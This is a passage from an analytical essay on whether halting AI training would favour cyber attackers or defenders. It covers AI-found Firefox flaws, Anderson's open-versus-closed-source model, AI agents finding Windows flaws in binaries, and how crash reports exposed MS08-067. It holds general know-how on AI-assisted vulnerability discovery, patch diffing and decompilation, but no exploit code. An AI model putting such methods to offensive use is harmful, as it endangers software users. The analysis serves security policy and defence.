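This weakens the claim that a halt mainly hurts defenders. Between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, new training improved both finding and exploiting flaws, but the clearest gain was in exploitation, the skill attackers need most. A halt in March 2026 would have left defenders with models that found many flaws and attackers with models that could rarely exploit them. A halt now would be too late to preserve that advantage, though it could still prevent further gains in exploitation. Models have continued to improve at it.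 InternetUA's *OpenAI представила GPT-6 Cyber* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised OpenAI model from November 2026, scored 48.5% on ExploitGym, up from 32.1% for GPT-5.6 Cyber.

Less capable models may already be good enough to attack machines that lack the latest update. Antipov (2026), in *Патч Firefox теперь подсказывает хакерам, как ломать старые версии*, reports that Mozilla saw signs in October that GLM 5.3, a successor to the Chinese model GLM-5.2, could turn a Firefox patch into an attack on older versions. Mozilla can respond without a better model. It has released updates more often since September and keeps detailed reports of fixed bugs private until most users have updated.

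### Could defenders find every flaw?

Mozilla thinks defenders can eventually win outright. Its *The zero-days are numbered* first explains why attackers have had the upper hand. Fuzzers cover some parts of a browser poorly. Human experts can find what fuzzers miss by reading the source code, but there are few of them and they work slowly. An attacker can pay an expert to spend months looking for a single flaw, while a defender can't afford to have experts examine the whole program that closely. If a model can cheaply find everything an expert can, attackers lose that advantage.

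Mozilla's engineers, who have spent years studying the work of leading security researchers, have found no type of flaw that people can find and Mythos Preview can't. They also haven't seen it find a flaw that a top researcher couldn't have found. Mozilla disagrees with commentators who expect future models to discover entirely new kinds of flaws, reasoning that people designed Firefox in separate parts so that other people could understand it. It concludes that "the defects are finite" and that defenders will soon be able to find them all.

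The evidence since April suggests that Firefox still has many flaws, even if their number is finite. In May, Mozilla wrote that it had not yet found them all. In November, OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Cyber had found 81 previously unknown Firefox flaws, all of which Mozilla rated as high severity, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026). InternetUA adds that the model showed 30 known bugs to be more serious than previously thought. By November, Mozilla had been searching with frontier models for more than half a year.

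TecStudio's news article *Firefox 159 corrige 167 falhas de segurança descobertas com IA da OpenAI* (2026) gives a still larger number, crediting OpenAI's tools with all 167 security fixes in an October release. That doesn't match OpenAI's own figures, even if the 30 known bugs are included.

It is unclear how many of the 81 flaws were already in Firefox when Mythos Preview searched it, because developers add code all the time. Mozilla warns in a footnote that as AI writes more of the code, programs could become too complex for people to understand, and new flaws could appear faster than anyone can find them. In May, Mozilla planned to have models check each change as it arrives, which would catch at least some mistakes early.

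But to stay ahead, defenders only need to find and fix the flaws that attackers can find. Each stronger model that attackers can get lets them find more. During a halt, the number of flaws they can find would grow much more slowly, and repeated searches of the same code should leave fewer and fewer for them, as repeated fuzzing does. Mozilla's argument may therefore work better during a halt than it does now.

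Defenders can also rule out whole groups of attacks by changing a program's design. Security researchers had reported several sandbox escapes that relied on tampering with templates shared by many objects in the browser. Mozilla locked the templates instead of fixing the escapes one by one. It later saw in its logs that AI models had tried this route many times and failed.

### Have older models found the same flaws?

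Several people have tried to reproduce Mythos Preview's best-known discoveries with older or cheaper models. If they succeeded, defenders may have needed the new model less than Anthropic suggested. They chose the FreeBSD flaw and one in OpenBSD, another open-source operating system. The OpenBSD flaw was 27 years old and let an attacker crash a machine over the network.

The table draws on Ottenheimer, a fierce critic of Anthropic, and on the security newsletter Resilient Cyber. AISLE is a security company that searches for flaws with AI. Niels Provos is an engineer who wrote the faulty OpenBSD code in 1998, and clearbluejar is a security blog.

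| Test | Result | Could the models have had help? |
|---|---|---|
| AISLE, FreeBSD flaw | All eight models detected it, including a very small one that costs $0.11 per million tokens (short pieces of text) | Yes, if they received only the faulty code |
| AISLE, OpenBSD flaw | A small open model worked out the core of the flaw | Yes, for the same reason |
| clearbluejar, FreeBSD flaw | Two open-weight models found it on one consumer graphics card | Yes, because the flaw was already public |
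| Provos, OpenBSD flaw | Older commercial models and open-weight ones found it | Yes, because Provos knew the flaw |
| Provos, new flaws | Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and the open-weight GLM 5.1 found previously unknown flaws | Not with the answer, which nobody knew |
| AISLE, OpenSSL | Its system found all 12 flaws disclosed in a January 2026 release | Not with the answer, for the same reason |

The main objection to the first four tests is that recognising a flaw is much easier than finding it. The run that found the OpenBSD flaw cost Anthropic less than $50, but Anthropic couldn't know in advance which run would succeed, so it paid for about a thousand. Together they cost just under $20,000 and also turned up several dozen other findings. A model that receives only the faulty function skips most of that search. Neither Ottenheimer nor Resilient Cyber says how much code AISLE gave its models.

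A test that uses only faulty code also can't measure false alarms. A model that called every function dangerous would have scored eight out of eight but would be useless on a whole operating system. Mozilla gave up on its early experiments because of false alarms. In the Semgrep test described earlier, models reliably found the flaw only when they were given a description of it.

In a remark that Ottenheimer quotes, Provos answers part of this objection: "Vulnerability discovery is an orchestration problem, not a frontier-model problem." A good system can narrow the search without knowing where the flaw is. Anthropic's system, for instance, prompts the model to rate every file from 1 to 5 for how likely it is to contain an interesting flaw, and searches the highest-rated files first. A cheaper model could do the same, and a sanitizer could reject many of its false alarms. Mozilla's experience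 partly supports Provos, since its engineers got useful results from Opus 4.6 once they had built a system around it.

The FreeBSD flaw is weak evidence for either side. Ottenheimer notes that programmers at MIT fixed the same mistake in 2007, and that FreeBSD copied the unfixed version of the code a year later. The fix could therefore have been in Mythos Preview's training data, and Ottenheimer argues that the model had memorized it. The older models could have memorized it just as easily, so their success is less impressive too.

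Previously unknown flaws are better evidence. AISLE found its 12 flaws in OpenSSL, one of the most closely studied programs in the world, before Anthropic released either Opus 4.6 or Mythos Preview, so models from 2025 or earlier must have been enough. Resilient Cyber also credits AISLE with more than 180 confirmed flaws in over 30 projects. Good systems with older models can therefore find many flaws, but they might not have found the ones that Mythos Preview found.

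Ottenheimer also cites a larger comparison in which Cisco ran six frontier models over 1.8 billion lines of code, and concludes that the results don't depend on Mythos Preview. But Ottenheimer doesn't say how many flaws each model found, so the size of any difference between them is unclear.

Firefox is better evidence of how much existing models miss. After years of fuzzing and expert review, and several weeks of searching with Opus 4.6, Mythos Preview still found 180 high-severity flaws. After months of further searching, GPT-6 Cyber found another 81. The number of flaws remaining before each of these searches was probably even higher, since the newer models may have missed some too. But some of the 81 may be in new code, and the older models might have found some of the flaws in both groups if Mozilla had run them for longer.

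New models found serious flaws in Firefox that defenders had missed with older tools, so the first step of the case against a halt holds in practice. However, nobody has shown how many flaws the older tools would miss if defenders used them fully. If training stopped today, Firefox would probably still contain dozens of serious flaws that a future model could have found. Attackers would also have to find them without that model, so the main danger would come from skilled people who get more out of existing models than Mozilla does.

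## Windows and other closed software: how much source code is worth

Attackers can search the Firefox source code as easily as Mozilla can, but Microsoft keeps most of the Windows source code private, so attackers have to work from the compiled program. If that makes flaws much harder to find, Microsoft should stay ahead of attackers who use equally good models, whether or not AI training is halted. But AI models have become good at analyzing programs without their source code, so this advantage may be shrinking.

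### Why publishing source code might help neither side

Programmers have long disagreed about whether publishing source code makes software safer, because it helps both people who fix flaws and people who exploit them. In his 2002 paper *Security in Open versus Closed Systems*, the Cambridge researcher Ross Anderson argued that under standard assumptions the two effects cancel out exactly.

Anderson started from a model that engineers use to predict how reliable software becomes as they test it. As before, *p*ᵢ is the chance that one random test triggers flaw *i*, so the chance that *t* tests all miss it is roughly e^(−*p*ᵢ*t*). If developers fix every flaw they find, the chance that the next test triggers one of the remaining flaws is

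E(t) = Σᵢ pᵢ e^(−pᵢt) ≈ K/t

*K* is a constant that depends on how good the code was to begin with. The approximation holds when flaws vary widely in how hard they are to trigger, with about the same number at each order of magnitude. The invented program has this pattern, since each of its five flaws is ten times harder to trigger than the last. When the approximation holds, doubling the amount of testing halves the chance of a failure.

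Now suppose that nobody, including the developers, can read the source code, and that this makes every flaw λ times harder to trigger. Developers who run *t* tests then accomplish only as much as *t*/λ tests with the source would have. They leave more flaws behind, which by itself raises the chance of a failure by a factor of λ. But each further test is also λ times less likely to trigger any given flaw, which lowers the chance by the same factor:

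E(t) ≈ (1/λ) × K/(t/λ) = K/t

In Anderson's example, hiding the source makes flaws seven times harder to find, so one that used to take ten minutes to find takes over an hour. Developers fix fewer flaws, but attackers have more trouble finding the ones that remain, so an attacker has the same chance of success per test as when the source was open.

Anderson later spelled out the assumptions behind this result in *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)*. The program must have enough flaws for statistics to work, the flaws must be independent, testers must find them at random, and developers must fix them immediately. Anderson compared the result to the economic theorem that, under ideal conditions, a seller earns the same on average from any well-behaved auction. Real auctions often violate those conditions, and when European governments sold radio spectrum to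 phone companies, small differences in the rules led to huge differences in revenue. The theorem is useful because auction designers can learn from it which conditions to worry about.

### When only the vendor can read the code

For Windows, the assumption that clearly fails is that both sides have the same access. Microsoft's developers can test with the source, while attackers mostly test without it. After *t* tests by the developers, a further test with the source has a chance of about K/t of triggering a remaining flaw. For an attacker without the source, the chance is λ times lower:

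E(attacker) ≈ K/(λt)

The λ no longer cancels because it slows down only the attacker. If a vendor has searched a program for 10,000 hours and fixed everything it found, an attacker needs λ times as many hours to search it equally thoroughly. The last column of the table shows the results if attackers spend only 10,000 hours on each of a thousand copies of the invented five-flaw program, assuming 10,000 hours is enough for a billion tests.

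| How much the source speeds up the search | Hours an attacker needs to draw level | Extra hours compared with the vendor | Flaws found in 1,000 programs with only 10,000 hours each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven times | 70,000 | 60,000 | About 60 |
| Twice | 20,000 | 10,000 | About 200 |
| Not at all | 10,000 | None | About 300 |

Private source code is therefore valuable in this model, but it doesn't stop attackers from finding flaws. If having the code speeds up the search sevenfold, attackers without it find about 60 flaws instead of 300, but they can still reach 300 by searching seven times as long. Renting computers for AI agents is easier than recruiting thousands of experts, so a well-funded attacker can make up this difference more easily now than in 2002, though the vendor can also rent more computers.

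Anderson gave an example of how quickly outsiders can make up for not having the source code, even when having it is a large advantage. A few dozen employees might test a product with its source for a year, after which tens of thousands of volunteers test it without the source. Even if each employee is as effective as 100 volunteers, 50 employees equal 5,000 volunteers, so 30,000 volunteers would match the employees' year of work in two months. Attackers are less efficient than this because they don't pool their findings, and many will repeat one another's searches.

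Source code is worth least when a program has many flaws that are all hard to find. Anderson considers a program with a million flaws, each of which would take a billion hours to find on average. An attacker needs only one, which takes about 1,000 hours to find. A vendor that searches for a million hours will find about 1,000 flaws, leaving a 99.9% chance that it has missed the one the attacker found. Making the attacker seven times slower raises the search time to 7,000 hours, which a government could easily put in.

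Long before AI models could help, outsiders were finding flaws in Windows that Microsoft had missed. According to Directions on Microsoft (2004), Microsoft's developers spent several months examining the source code of Windows 2003 but missed a flaw in the code that handles a common data format. Researchers at the security company eEye found the flaw without the source. One explanation, from Anderson, is that people trying to break a system test it much more effectively than evaluators paid by the vendor.

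The size of λ matters a lot here, but few estimates of it exist. Anderson cites a 1999 paper by the software researchers Norman Fenton and Martin Neil that suggests a value between 3 and 5 for mature systems. The paper came out decades before AI models could read machine code.

### What AI models find in Windows without its source

A compiler discards much of what makes source code readable, including comments, many names and the description of how data is organised. A decompiler can translate the machine code back into something that looks like source code, but it can't restore what the compiler discarded. For example, decompiled Windows code may refer to a print setting only as the value stored 80 bytes into some object, even though the programmer wrote the setting's name.

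In *Agentic Vulnerability Reasoning on COTS Binaries*, Lee, Kim and Zhang (2026) of the University of Illinois tested how well AI agents cope with this. They chose 20 components of Windows services that run in the background and carry out requests from ordinary programs. These services have more privileges than the programs that call them, so a flaw can let a program gain extra privileges. They looked for one type of flaw, in which two nearly simultaneous requests interfere with each other, for example when one releases a block of memory that the other is still using.

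The 20 components contain 379 entry functions, the functions that an outside program can call. The researchers confirmed that 64 were vulnerable. They compared two general-purpose coding agents, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, with their own agent, SLYP. All three could use a decompiler. SLYP also had tools that traced calls between functions, looked up how to start each Windows service, and ran test programs under a debugger to see whether the service crashed.

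| Agent | Model | Vulnerable functions found (of 64) | False alarms | Cases confirmed with a crash (of 40) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SLYP | GPT-5.4 | 64 | 2 | 23 |
| SLYP | Opus 4.6 | 64 | 4 | 27 |
| Codex | GPT-5.4 | 61 | 5 | 0 |
| Codex with SLYP's tools | GPT-5.4 | 64 | 7 | 22 |
| Claude Code | Opus 4.6 | 49 | 17 | 0 |
| Claude Code with SLYP's tools | Opus 4.6 | 62 | 4 | 26 |

Codex took less than five minutes per component to find 61 of the 64 functions. SLYP took about 35 minutes with the same model and found the other three. They differed more in confirming flaws. SLYP with Opus 4.6 produced a working crash in 67.5% of cases, while the default agents produced none. But the default agents couldn't run tests against the service and see the results, so their failure reflects missing tools more than weak models. With SLYP's tools, both default agents did almost as well as SLYP. A crash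 is also still far from an attack that gains control of the machine.

Even the weakest of the six models that Lee and colleagues tried in SLYP, Haiku 4.5, found many of the flaws (42 vulnerable functions), although it confirmed only 12.5% of cases. The researchers also rebuilt and improved a static analyser designed specifically for this type of flaw. It found at most 35 functions and raised 216 false alarms.

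The team found 39 zero-days, 31 in Windows services and 8 in drivers that run inside the kernel. They reported all 39 to Microsoft, which paid $203,000 in rewards. The models are unlikely to have memorised these flaws, because Microsoft patched them after the models' training data ended.

SLYP's perfect score is out of 64 flaws that the researchers either confirmed from the three agents' findings or took from other people's earlier reports. Any flaw that everyone missed is not counted. The researchers ran each agent three times and counted its best run for each component. They favoured services that earlier researchers had not explored, where flaws may be more common than in the rest of Windows.

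The agents also had more than a stripped binary to work with, because SLYP's tools used the debug symbols that Microsoft publishes. These files help programmers investigate crashes and include the names of functions. An attacker has a harder task if the vendor publishes no symbols.

The study's main limitation for estimating the value of source code is that it did not also give the same agents the source of the same components. Its results are compatible with an agent with the source finding the same 64 functions in half the time, which would make λ about 2 for this type of flaw. They are also compatible with that agent finding 200, which would mean that the agents without the source missed most of what Microsoft could find.

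Microsoft could run this test on its own code. Anyone else could run it on open-source software by compiling a program, stripping the symbols from the binary, and giving the same agent either the source or the binary, with equal computing time. Anderson suggested a similar study two decades ago, using a program that had split into an open and a closed version.

The study shows that Microsoft hadn't made full use of its access. It had the source code of every component, yet outsiders found 39 flaws with models older or weaker than Mythos Preview. Microsoft could therefore improve without a new model, by searching its source at least as hard as the Illinois team searched the binaries.

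### Rebuilding the missing source

Fully stripped programs are harder to analyse, but a better method can make up for some of the missing information. The system in *Veritas* (Zheng, Jana and colleagues, 2026) first uses conventional program analysis to trace how outside data reaches an operation that could read or write past the end of a block of memory. A language model then judges each path, and AI agents run the program to check the model's conclusion. The system found 90% of the flaws in a set of known cases, as well as a previously unknown flaw in Apple software.

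In one example from Zheng and colleagues, their system found a flaw in a stripped binary that Claude Code, using Opus 4.6, had dismissed after reading the source. Claude Code noticed that the program used the same number to set the size of a memory block and to decide how many items to write into it, and concluded that the two would always match. It overlooked a multiplication by eight. When the number is very large, the result is too big for the computer to store, and the block ends up far too small. Zheng and colleagues chose this case to illustrate their argument, so it is weak evidence of how often such mistakes happen. A vendor could also give the source code to a careful system like theirs, which might then do better.

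Carlini and colleagues first had Mythos Preview reconstruct the source code. They then gave it the reconstruction and the original binary, and told it to check its findings against the binary because the reconstruction could be wrong. They found attacks that could crash servers remotely, take full control of smartphones and gain extra rights on desktop operating systems. Vendors had not yet fixed any of the flaws behind these attacks when Anthropic described them, so outsiders couldn't check the details.

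XBOW, an outside company that sells AI penetration tests (authorised attacks meant to expose weaknesses), had early access to the model and was also impressed. In the company's evaluation, *Mythos for Offensive Security*, Ziegler (2026) counts reverse engineering, or working out how a finished program operates, among the model's most striking results. He says the model coped with unusual firmware that required more than recognising familiar patterns, but he gives no numbers for reverse engineering.

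Hobbyists who rebuild old video games have published more precise results. In *500+ Billion Tokens Later*, Maurice Heumann (2026) describes spending three months with AI agents, and some human helpers, rebuilding the source code of a popular first-person shooter. He doesn't name the game, and hints that this is because of pressure from its corporate owner. Tom's Hardware's *Dev used AI agents and more than 500 billion tokens* identifies it as the 2009 version of Call of Duty: Modern Warfare 2, and reports that 83% of the rebuilt functions compile to machine code that matches the publisher's byte for byte.

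This used to take teams of volunteers years. Within a week of Heumann's post, the hobbyist site decomp.dev announced that it was closing. *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down* (Koebler, 2026) attributes the closure to AI having made the work too easy.

Games are a favourable case, however. TechSpot's *Decompilation on Steroids*, which also mentions Photoshop and bank mainframe software, attributes the speed partly to having an answer to check against. An agent can compile its attempt, compare the result with the original and keep trying until the two match. An agent searching for flaws has no such answer and can't tell how many it has missed. The rebuilt code also lacks the programmers' comments, records of past bugs and reasons for writing it as they did.

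If rebuilt code compiles, whoever has it can still add the coverage markers and sanitizers that make fuzzing effective, as the original developers can. Where a function matches the original byte for byte, the copy has the same flaws, so what someone learns from it applies to the real product.

Rebuilding a whole program is expensive. Even at $0.11 per million tokens, the price of the very small model in AISLE's FreeBSD test, 500 billion tokens would cost $55,000, and frontier models cost much more. But attackers rarely need the whole program. SLYP used around 3 million tokens per Windows component, so searching all 20 components three times would take roughly 200 million tokens, less than a thousandth of what Heumann used.

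### Software that attackers can't download

Attackers can copy and take apart the programs discussed so far, but a web application runs mostly on its owner's servers. Visitors receive only the pages and scripts that the servers send, so an attacker has to infer from the outside how the rest works.

Aikido, a security company, compared more than 1,000 AI penetration tests, some with access to source code and some without. Brown's *Why code access drives higher ROI in AI Pentesting* reports that the tests with source code found seven times as many high-severity and critical flaws. They also launched an average of 15 agents per finding, compared with 31 in the tests without it.

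λ measures effort, so the second figure is closer to it than the first, which gives a λ of about 2. The first figure measures findings, and its match with the seven in Anderson's example is a coincidence. Under Anderson's model, a twofold difference in effort can't explain a sevenfold difference in findings. In the invented five-flaw program, for instance, doubling the number of tests from one billion to two billion increases the number of flaws found by only about a fifth.

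The tests with source may simply have been larger. If they found seven times as many flaws of every severity, they must have used more than three times as many agents. Some flaws are also probably almost impossible to detect from outside, however long an agent tries. Brown says that tests with source covered flaws in access control five times as deeply and flaws in login logic three times as deeply. Some other types turned up only with the source, including flaws that let an outsider trick a server into sending requests for them. For web applications, it is therefore better to treat λ as a range, from about one for flaws visible from outside to practically infinite for some that aren't.

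Aikido, where Brown is a product marketing manager, has an interest in these numbers because it sells tests that use customers' source code. The comparison would also mislead if customers who share their code tend to have different applications, or more flaws, than those who don't.

XBOW has the opposite interest, because it sells tests of live websites as an attacker sees them. Its benchmark uses open-source web applications with known flaws, and its agents have 80 actions to prove that they can exploit each flaw. Ziegler reports that removing access to the live site hurt Mythos Preview's performance more than removing the source code, even though every flaw is visible in the code. A model that can only read the code can't test its ideas. This makes source code alone less valuable, but an outside attacker can also reach the live site, and a defender can combine that access with the source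 code, which is how XBOW got its best results.

On XBOW's benchmark, a stronger model made source code more valuable. Mythos Preview missed 55% fewer flaws than Opus 4.6 when it had the source and 42% fewer when it didn't. If Opus 4.6 had missed twice as many flaws without the source as with it, for example, Mythos Preview would miss about 2.6 times as many without it.

That fits part of the argument in *The cybersecurity doomerism around Mythos doesn't match what we see*, by another Aikido employee, Sooraj Shah. Shah argues that AI testing is limited by how much information an agent has about the system rather than by how capable its model is, and that this favours defenders. In XBOW's tests, the stronger model did much better than the weaker one even without the source code, so Shah goes too far when he writes that without enough context, even the most advanced models fail to outperform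 lightweight open ones. He accepts that defenders' advantage isn't permanent, because AI will make it easier to work out how a system operates, but he expects that attackers will never match someone who has the code, login credentials and internal documentation of how the parts fit together.

### Shipped programs and hosted services during a halt

Private source code now looks like a weak defence for shipped programs such as Windows. Attackers can study their own copy for as long as they like, and the vendor has no way of noticing. Agents that cost little to run found dozens of vulnerable functions without the source, at least for the type of flaw in the Illinois study. Microsoft may still find flaws faster than attackers can, but nobody has published how much faster, and for some types of flaw the difference could be close to zero. Secrecy helps even less after a flaw is fixed, because attackers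 can compare the new version with the old one to see what changed.

The vendor keeps its head start on unreleased code and its control over the official product even if attackers get good at reading binaries.

Hosted services keep much more of the advantage, as long as nobody steals their source code. Attackers can't decompile code that stays on the owner's servers, so they have to send their tests there, where the owner can record, slow or block them. The owner can also fix a flaw for every user at once. Based on Aikido's figures, having the source appears to at least halve the effort of finding a flaw and to expose some flaws that outsiders would never see. The real advantage may be smaller, given who collected the data.

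The important factor is whether attackers can get a copy of the program, which isn't always clear from how people use it. For example, if a hospital runs a purchased web application on its own server, attackers may be able to get the same product and study it on their own computers.

A training halt would not stop defenders of shipped programs from losing the advantage that source code gives them. Models that can analyse binaries already exist, and the tools around them can keep improving without further training. With the same version of Opus 4.6, SLYP's tools raised Claude Code's score from 49 functions to 62 and its confirmed cases from 0 to 26. Other people could build similar tools for other products during a halt.

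Restricting one model wouldn't stop the skill from spreading either. Sceptics of Mythos Preview, cited by the research group Epoch AI, say OpenAI's GPT-5.5 performs about as well on a range of cyber benchmarks. Attackers can also use open-weight models such as GLM-5.2, which is probably at least as capable as Haiku 4.5, the weakest model in the Illinois study.

But a halt would limit how far the erosion could go. Carlini and colleagues write that Anthropic didn't explicitly train Mythos Preview for its security skills, which came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and working independently. A halt would stop such improvements. Attackers would eventually get most of what existing models can do with binaries, but not a successor that reads machine code as easily as source.

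If XBOW's result holds more widely, future models would help people who have the source code more than people who don't. A halt would then deprive defenders of hosted services, such as web applications, of that added advantage. They would keep the advantage they have now, since a halt gives attackers no new way to obtain the code.

Vendors of shipped programs can also make up for a shrinking λ by searching longer. In Anderson's model, an attacker's chance of success per test is K/(λt), where *t* is the vendor's search time. If better tools reduce λ from 7 to 1, a vendor that used to search for 10,000 hours would have to search for 70,000 to keep attackers' chances the same. With existing AI models, most of the extra search would require more computers rather than more experts. The vendor could use part of it to search its own binaries for flaws, as an attacker would.

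## Windows Error Reporting and the discovery of MS08-067: what crash reports reveal

An attacker can study a copy of Windows, but they normally can't see how it fails on other people's machines. Microsoft can, because Windows sends it a report when a program crashes, if the user agrees. In 2008, one of these reports led Microsoft to a zero-day that hackers were using against computers in Asia. Microsoft fixed the flaw in security update MS08-067.

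### From a crash to a report

Windows Error Reporting has collected crash reports since 1999. *Debugging in the (Very) Large* (Glerum, Kinshumann and colleagues, 2009) describes its first ten years, by the end of which it covered about a billion computers. When a program crashes, Windows creates a short label from the program's name and version, the component that failed and the position of the failing instruction. It then sends the label to Microsoft. More than 90% of reports contain only this label, because Microsoft already has enough information about the crash.

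For the rest, Microsoft's servers request a minidump, a small extract from the computer's memory. It shows the functions the program was running, the components it had loaded and their versions, and the 256 bytes of code around the failing instruction. If that isn't enough, programmers can request more data, such as a log file or a full copy of the program's memory, from the next machine that has the same crash.

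The labels sort reports into groups, or "buckets", that should each contain the crashes from one bug. Microsoft's servers then correct the sorting with about 500 further rules. For example, some functions only copy data, so the servers skip them and look for the function that gave them bad data. Microsoft's internal debugging files also link each component to its exact source code, so an engineer can go straight from a crash to the code behind it.

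Programmers usually start with the largest buckets, since the bugs behind them affect the most people. This worked well for Windows Vista. Static analysis and similar tools had already led to over 100,000 fixes, but crash reports from test users exposed another 5,000 bugs.

Large buckets also reveal widespread malware. In February 2007 a malicious program called Renos made the Windows desktop crash and restart in a loop, and reports rose from zero to almost 1.2 million a day. Microsoft's *Another interesting detail from the analysis of Windows Error Reporting data* (2008) describes an analysis of Windows Explorer crashes in which variants of one virus were the six most common causes. The sixth caused 80 times as many reports as the most common ordinary bug.

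An attack on a few chosen people produces very small buckets, which are easy to ignore. Glerum and colleagues assumed that any report alone in its bucket had been put there by mistake, because "real bugs are always encountered more than once". That assumption is sensible for ordinary bugs, but a careful attacker may leave only one report.

### How Microsoft learned to pick out attacks

John Lambert, a security engineer at Microsoft, told Rhysider, host of the podcast Darknet Diaries, that the 2008 discovery began a year earlier, when a customer reported an attack on the Windows program that looks up internet addresses. The program rarely crashed, and when Lambert checked its crash reports, he found that the only recent ones came from attacks. Microsoft had received evidence of the attack well before the customer reported it, but nobody had recognised it.

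Lambert then studied why exploits fail. For example, an exploit written for the English version of Windows may fail on the Chinese version, which differs slightly internally. In the 2015 blog post *The Inside Story Behind MS08-067*, quoted by Unangst (2017), Lambert joked that he had joined the world's smallest profession, "that of an exploit failure engineer".

Microsoft was receiving over a billion crash reports a month. Lambert's team first looked at crashes in the programs that attackers favour and at the moments when exploits usually run. A malicious Word document, for instance, usually attacks as soon as someone opens it, so a crash an hour later is less suspicious. The team then looked for the patterns that failed exploits leave in memory. These filters cut the billion reports to millions and then to hundreds of thousands.

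### The crash report of 25 September 2008

On 25 September 2008, Lambert opened a report about a Windows background process that had already produced millions of crashes. Most came from attacks on a flaw that Microsoft had fixed in 2006, and at first this crash looked like another. But the exploit code in its memory used a technique Lambert had never seen in attacks on the old flaw. The list of loaded components showed that the machine had the 2006 fix, so the attacker had to be using a different flaw.

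Lambert couldn't find the flaw in the source code and asked a colleague, Andrew, for help. Andrew was reluctant to take engineers off confirmed flaws to chase a single crash, but he found the flaw after a couple of days. An attacker could use it to take over a Windows computer over the internet, without a password or any action by the user. It was also "wormable", meaning that a program could use it to spread from machine to machine by itself.

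Microsoft had the source code and had already repaired a 2006 flaw in the same component, yet it missed this second critical flaw. The crash report helped its engineers see where to look again.

The rest of the timeline comes from Mador, Childs and Misner, in *MS08-067*, a slide deck by three people who worked on the response, and from their recollections in LevelBlue's *10 Years On*:

| Date in 2008 | Event |
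|---|---|
| 17 August | The attacks begin |
| 25 September | Lambert opens the crash report |
| 6 October | Microsoft starts its emergency response |
| 10 October | Microsoft plans to release a fix in November |
| 15 October | Microsoft sees 12 attacks, up from one or two a day |
| 23 October | Microsoft releases the fix early |

Lambert used crash reports from Malaysia, Japan and Singapore to follow the attacks as they spread. All the attacks tried to contact the same server in Japan. Because the reports showed only failed attacks, Microsoft didn't know how many had succeeded. Twelve reported attacks in a day was still a small number, but Misner, who led the response, argued that only the attacker's good intentions were preventing a worm.

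After the release, Microsoft obtained logs from the attackers' servers and found that the jump on 15 October had been part of a much larger build-up. The labels on a chart in the slide deck add up to about 55 events that Microsoft knew of before the release and about 720 that it learned of later. The chart doesn't give its units, but if each event was an attack, Microsoft had seen about 7% of them before the release. The events it knew of were enough for Microsoft to bring the fix forward by several weeks.

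These accounts all come from people who worked at Microsoft and had reason to be proud of the outcome. But Microsoft's *More detail about MS08-067, the out-of-band netapi32.dll security update* (2008), published the day the update was released, already reported targeted attacks on fully patched machines. According to Misner, other security companies were still scrambling to find those attacks then.

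### Machines that stayed unpatched

Lambert says the original attacker's crash reports stopped on the day Microsoft released the fix. Within about a day, new reports arrived from security companies that had worked out the flaw from the patch and were testing it. Reavey (2008) wrote in *Microsoft Security Advisory 958963* that working exploit code was public almost five days after the release.

Users installed the update on 409 million systems in the first week, compared with 36 million after the Blaster worm in 2003. Mador and colleagues date the first worm to use the flaw, Conficker.A, to 21 November. It attacked only unpatched machines and rarely succeeded. Conficker.B followed at the end of December and could also spread through weak passwords and USB drives. Rhysider says that 30% of Windows computers still lacked the update in January and that Conficker eventually infected ten million.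 Some of the infected computers may have had the update, since Conficker.B could spread without the flaw.

Because Microsoft discovered the flaw early, its customers had 29 days to install the fix before the first worm appeared. They might get much less time now that AI models can build exploits from published patches.

### Checking a random sample of memory

Ordinary crash reports often point to the wrong place. A program that writes past the end of a block of memory, or uses a block it has already released, may crash much later in unrelated code. The sanitizers used in fuzzing catch such errors immediately, but they slow programs too much for everyday use.

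In *GWP-ASan*, Serebryany, Denton and colleagues (2023) describe a way around this by checking only a few randomly chosen blocks of memory on each user's machine. GWP-ASan places each chosen block in its own area of memory, between two locked areas. If the program tries to read or write in a locked area, the processor stops it at once. When the program returns the block, GWP-ASan locks that block's area too, so any later use also causes a crash. The crash report shows where the program requested, returned and misused the block.

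The slowdown is close to zero because so few blocks get this treatment. A single machine will rarely catch anything, but millions of machines together catch a lot:

| Software | Published results by late 2023 |
|---|---|
| Google's servers | Over 550 bugs fixed in 2023 |
| Chrome | 271 bugs filed, 176 of them possibly exploitable |
| Android system programs | 1,972 distinct errors detected in 60 days |
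| Apple's own programs | 3,748 bugs filed, 1,438 of them fixed with a code change (most of the others were duplicates) |
| Firefox, test version only | 9 bugs |

Apple's developers had to close only 13 of their reports without working out the cause. Some of the bugs they fixed were in code that had not changed for over 20 years. In Chrome, GWP-ASan was the first to detect 80% of the bugs, probably because one of its reports can be enough to act on. Chrome's developers can rarely do much with a single ordinary crash report.

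GWP-ASan could also expose an exploit that works perfectly on most machines. If the exploit misuses a block of memory that GWP-ASan happens to be guarding, the program crashes and sends a report. But this is very unlikely on any one machine, so Serebryany and colleagues stress that GWP-ASan is "not a security mitigation". About half the bugs it finds appear only once, and the researchers suspect that many others never appear.

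### Fifty targets or five million users

Suppose each use of a flaw has a chance *q* of producing a report. The chance of at least one report from *n* uses is

P = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

This is the formula for a fuzzer finding a flaw, except that the users' machines now do the testing.

The value of *q* for GWP-ASan depends on the system. Android enables it in one of every 128 program launches, and then guards only some blocks. Meta's default sampling rate in its Android apps is 1 in 1,000. The first three rows of the table cover a range of possibilities and assume that every user sends reports. The last three are for ordinary crashes caused by failed exploits and assume that half of users send reports. That is roughly the rate Glerum and colleagues estimated for Windows XP. The rate for Vista was 70% to 80%.

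| Source of the report | Chance per use | Chance of at least one report from 50 uses | Expected reports from 5 million uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| GWP-ASan, every block in 1 of 128 launches | 1 in 128 | 32% | 39,000 |
| GWP-ASan, 1 in 1,000 overall | 1 in 1,000 | 4.9% | 5,000 |
| GWP-ASan, 1 in 1,000 blocks in 1 of 128 launches | 1 in 128,000 | 0.04% | 39 |
| Exploit that crashes 1 target in 10 | 1 in 20 | 92% | 250,000 |
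| Exploit that crashes 1 target in 100 | 1 in 200 | 22% | 25,000 |
| Exploit that crashes 1 target in 1,000 | 1 in 2,000 | 2.5% | 2,500 |

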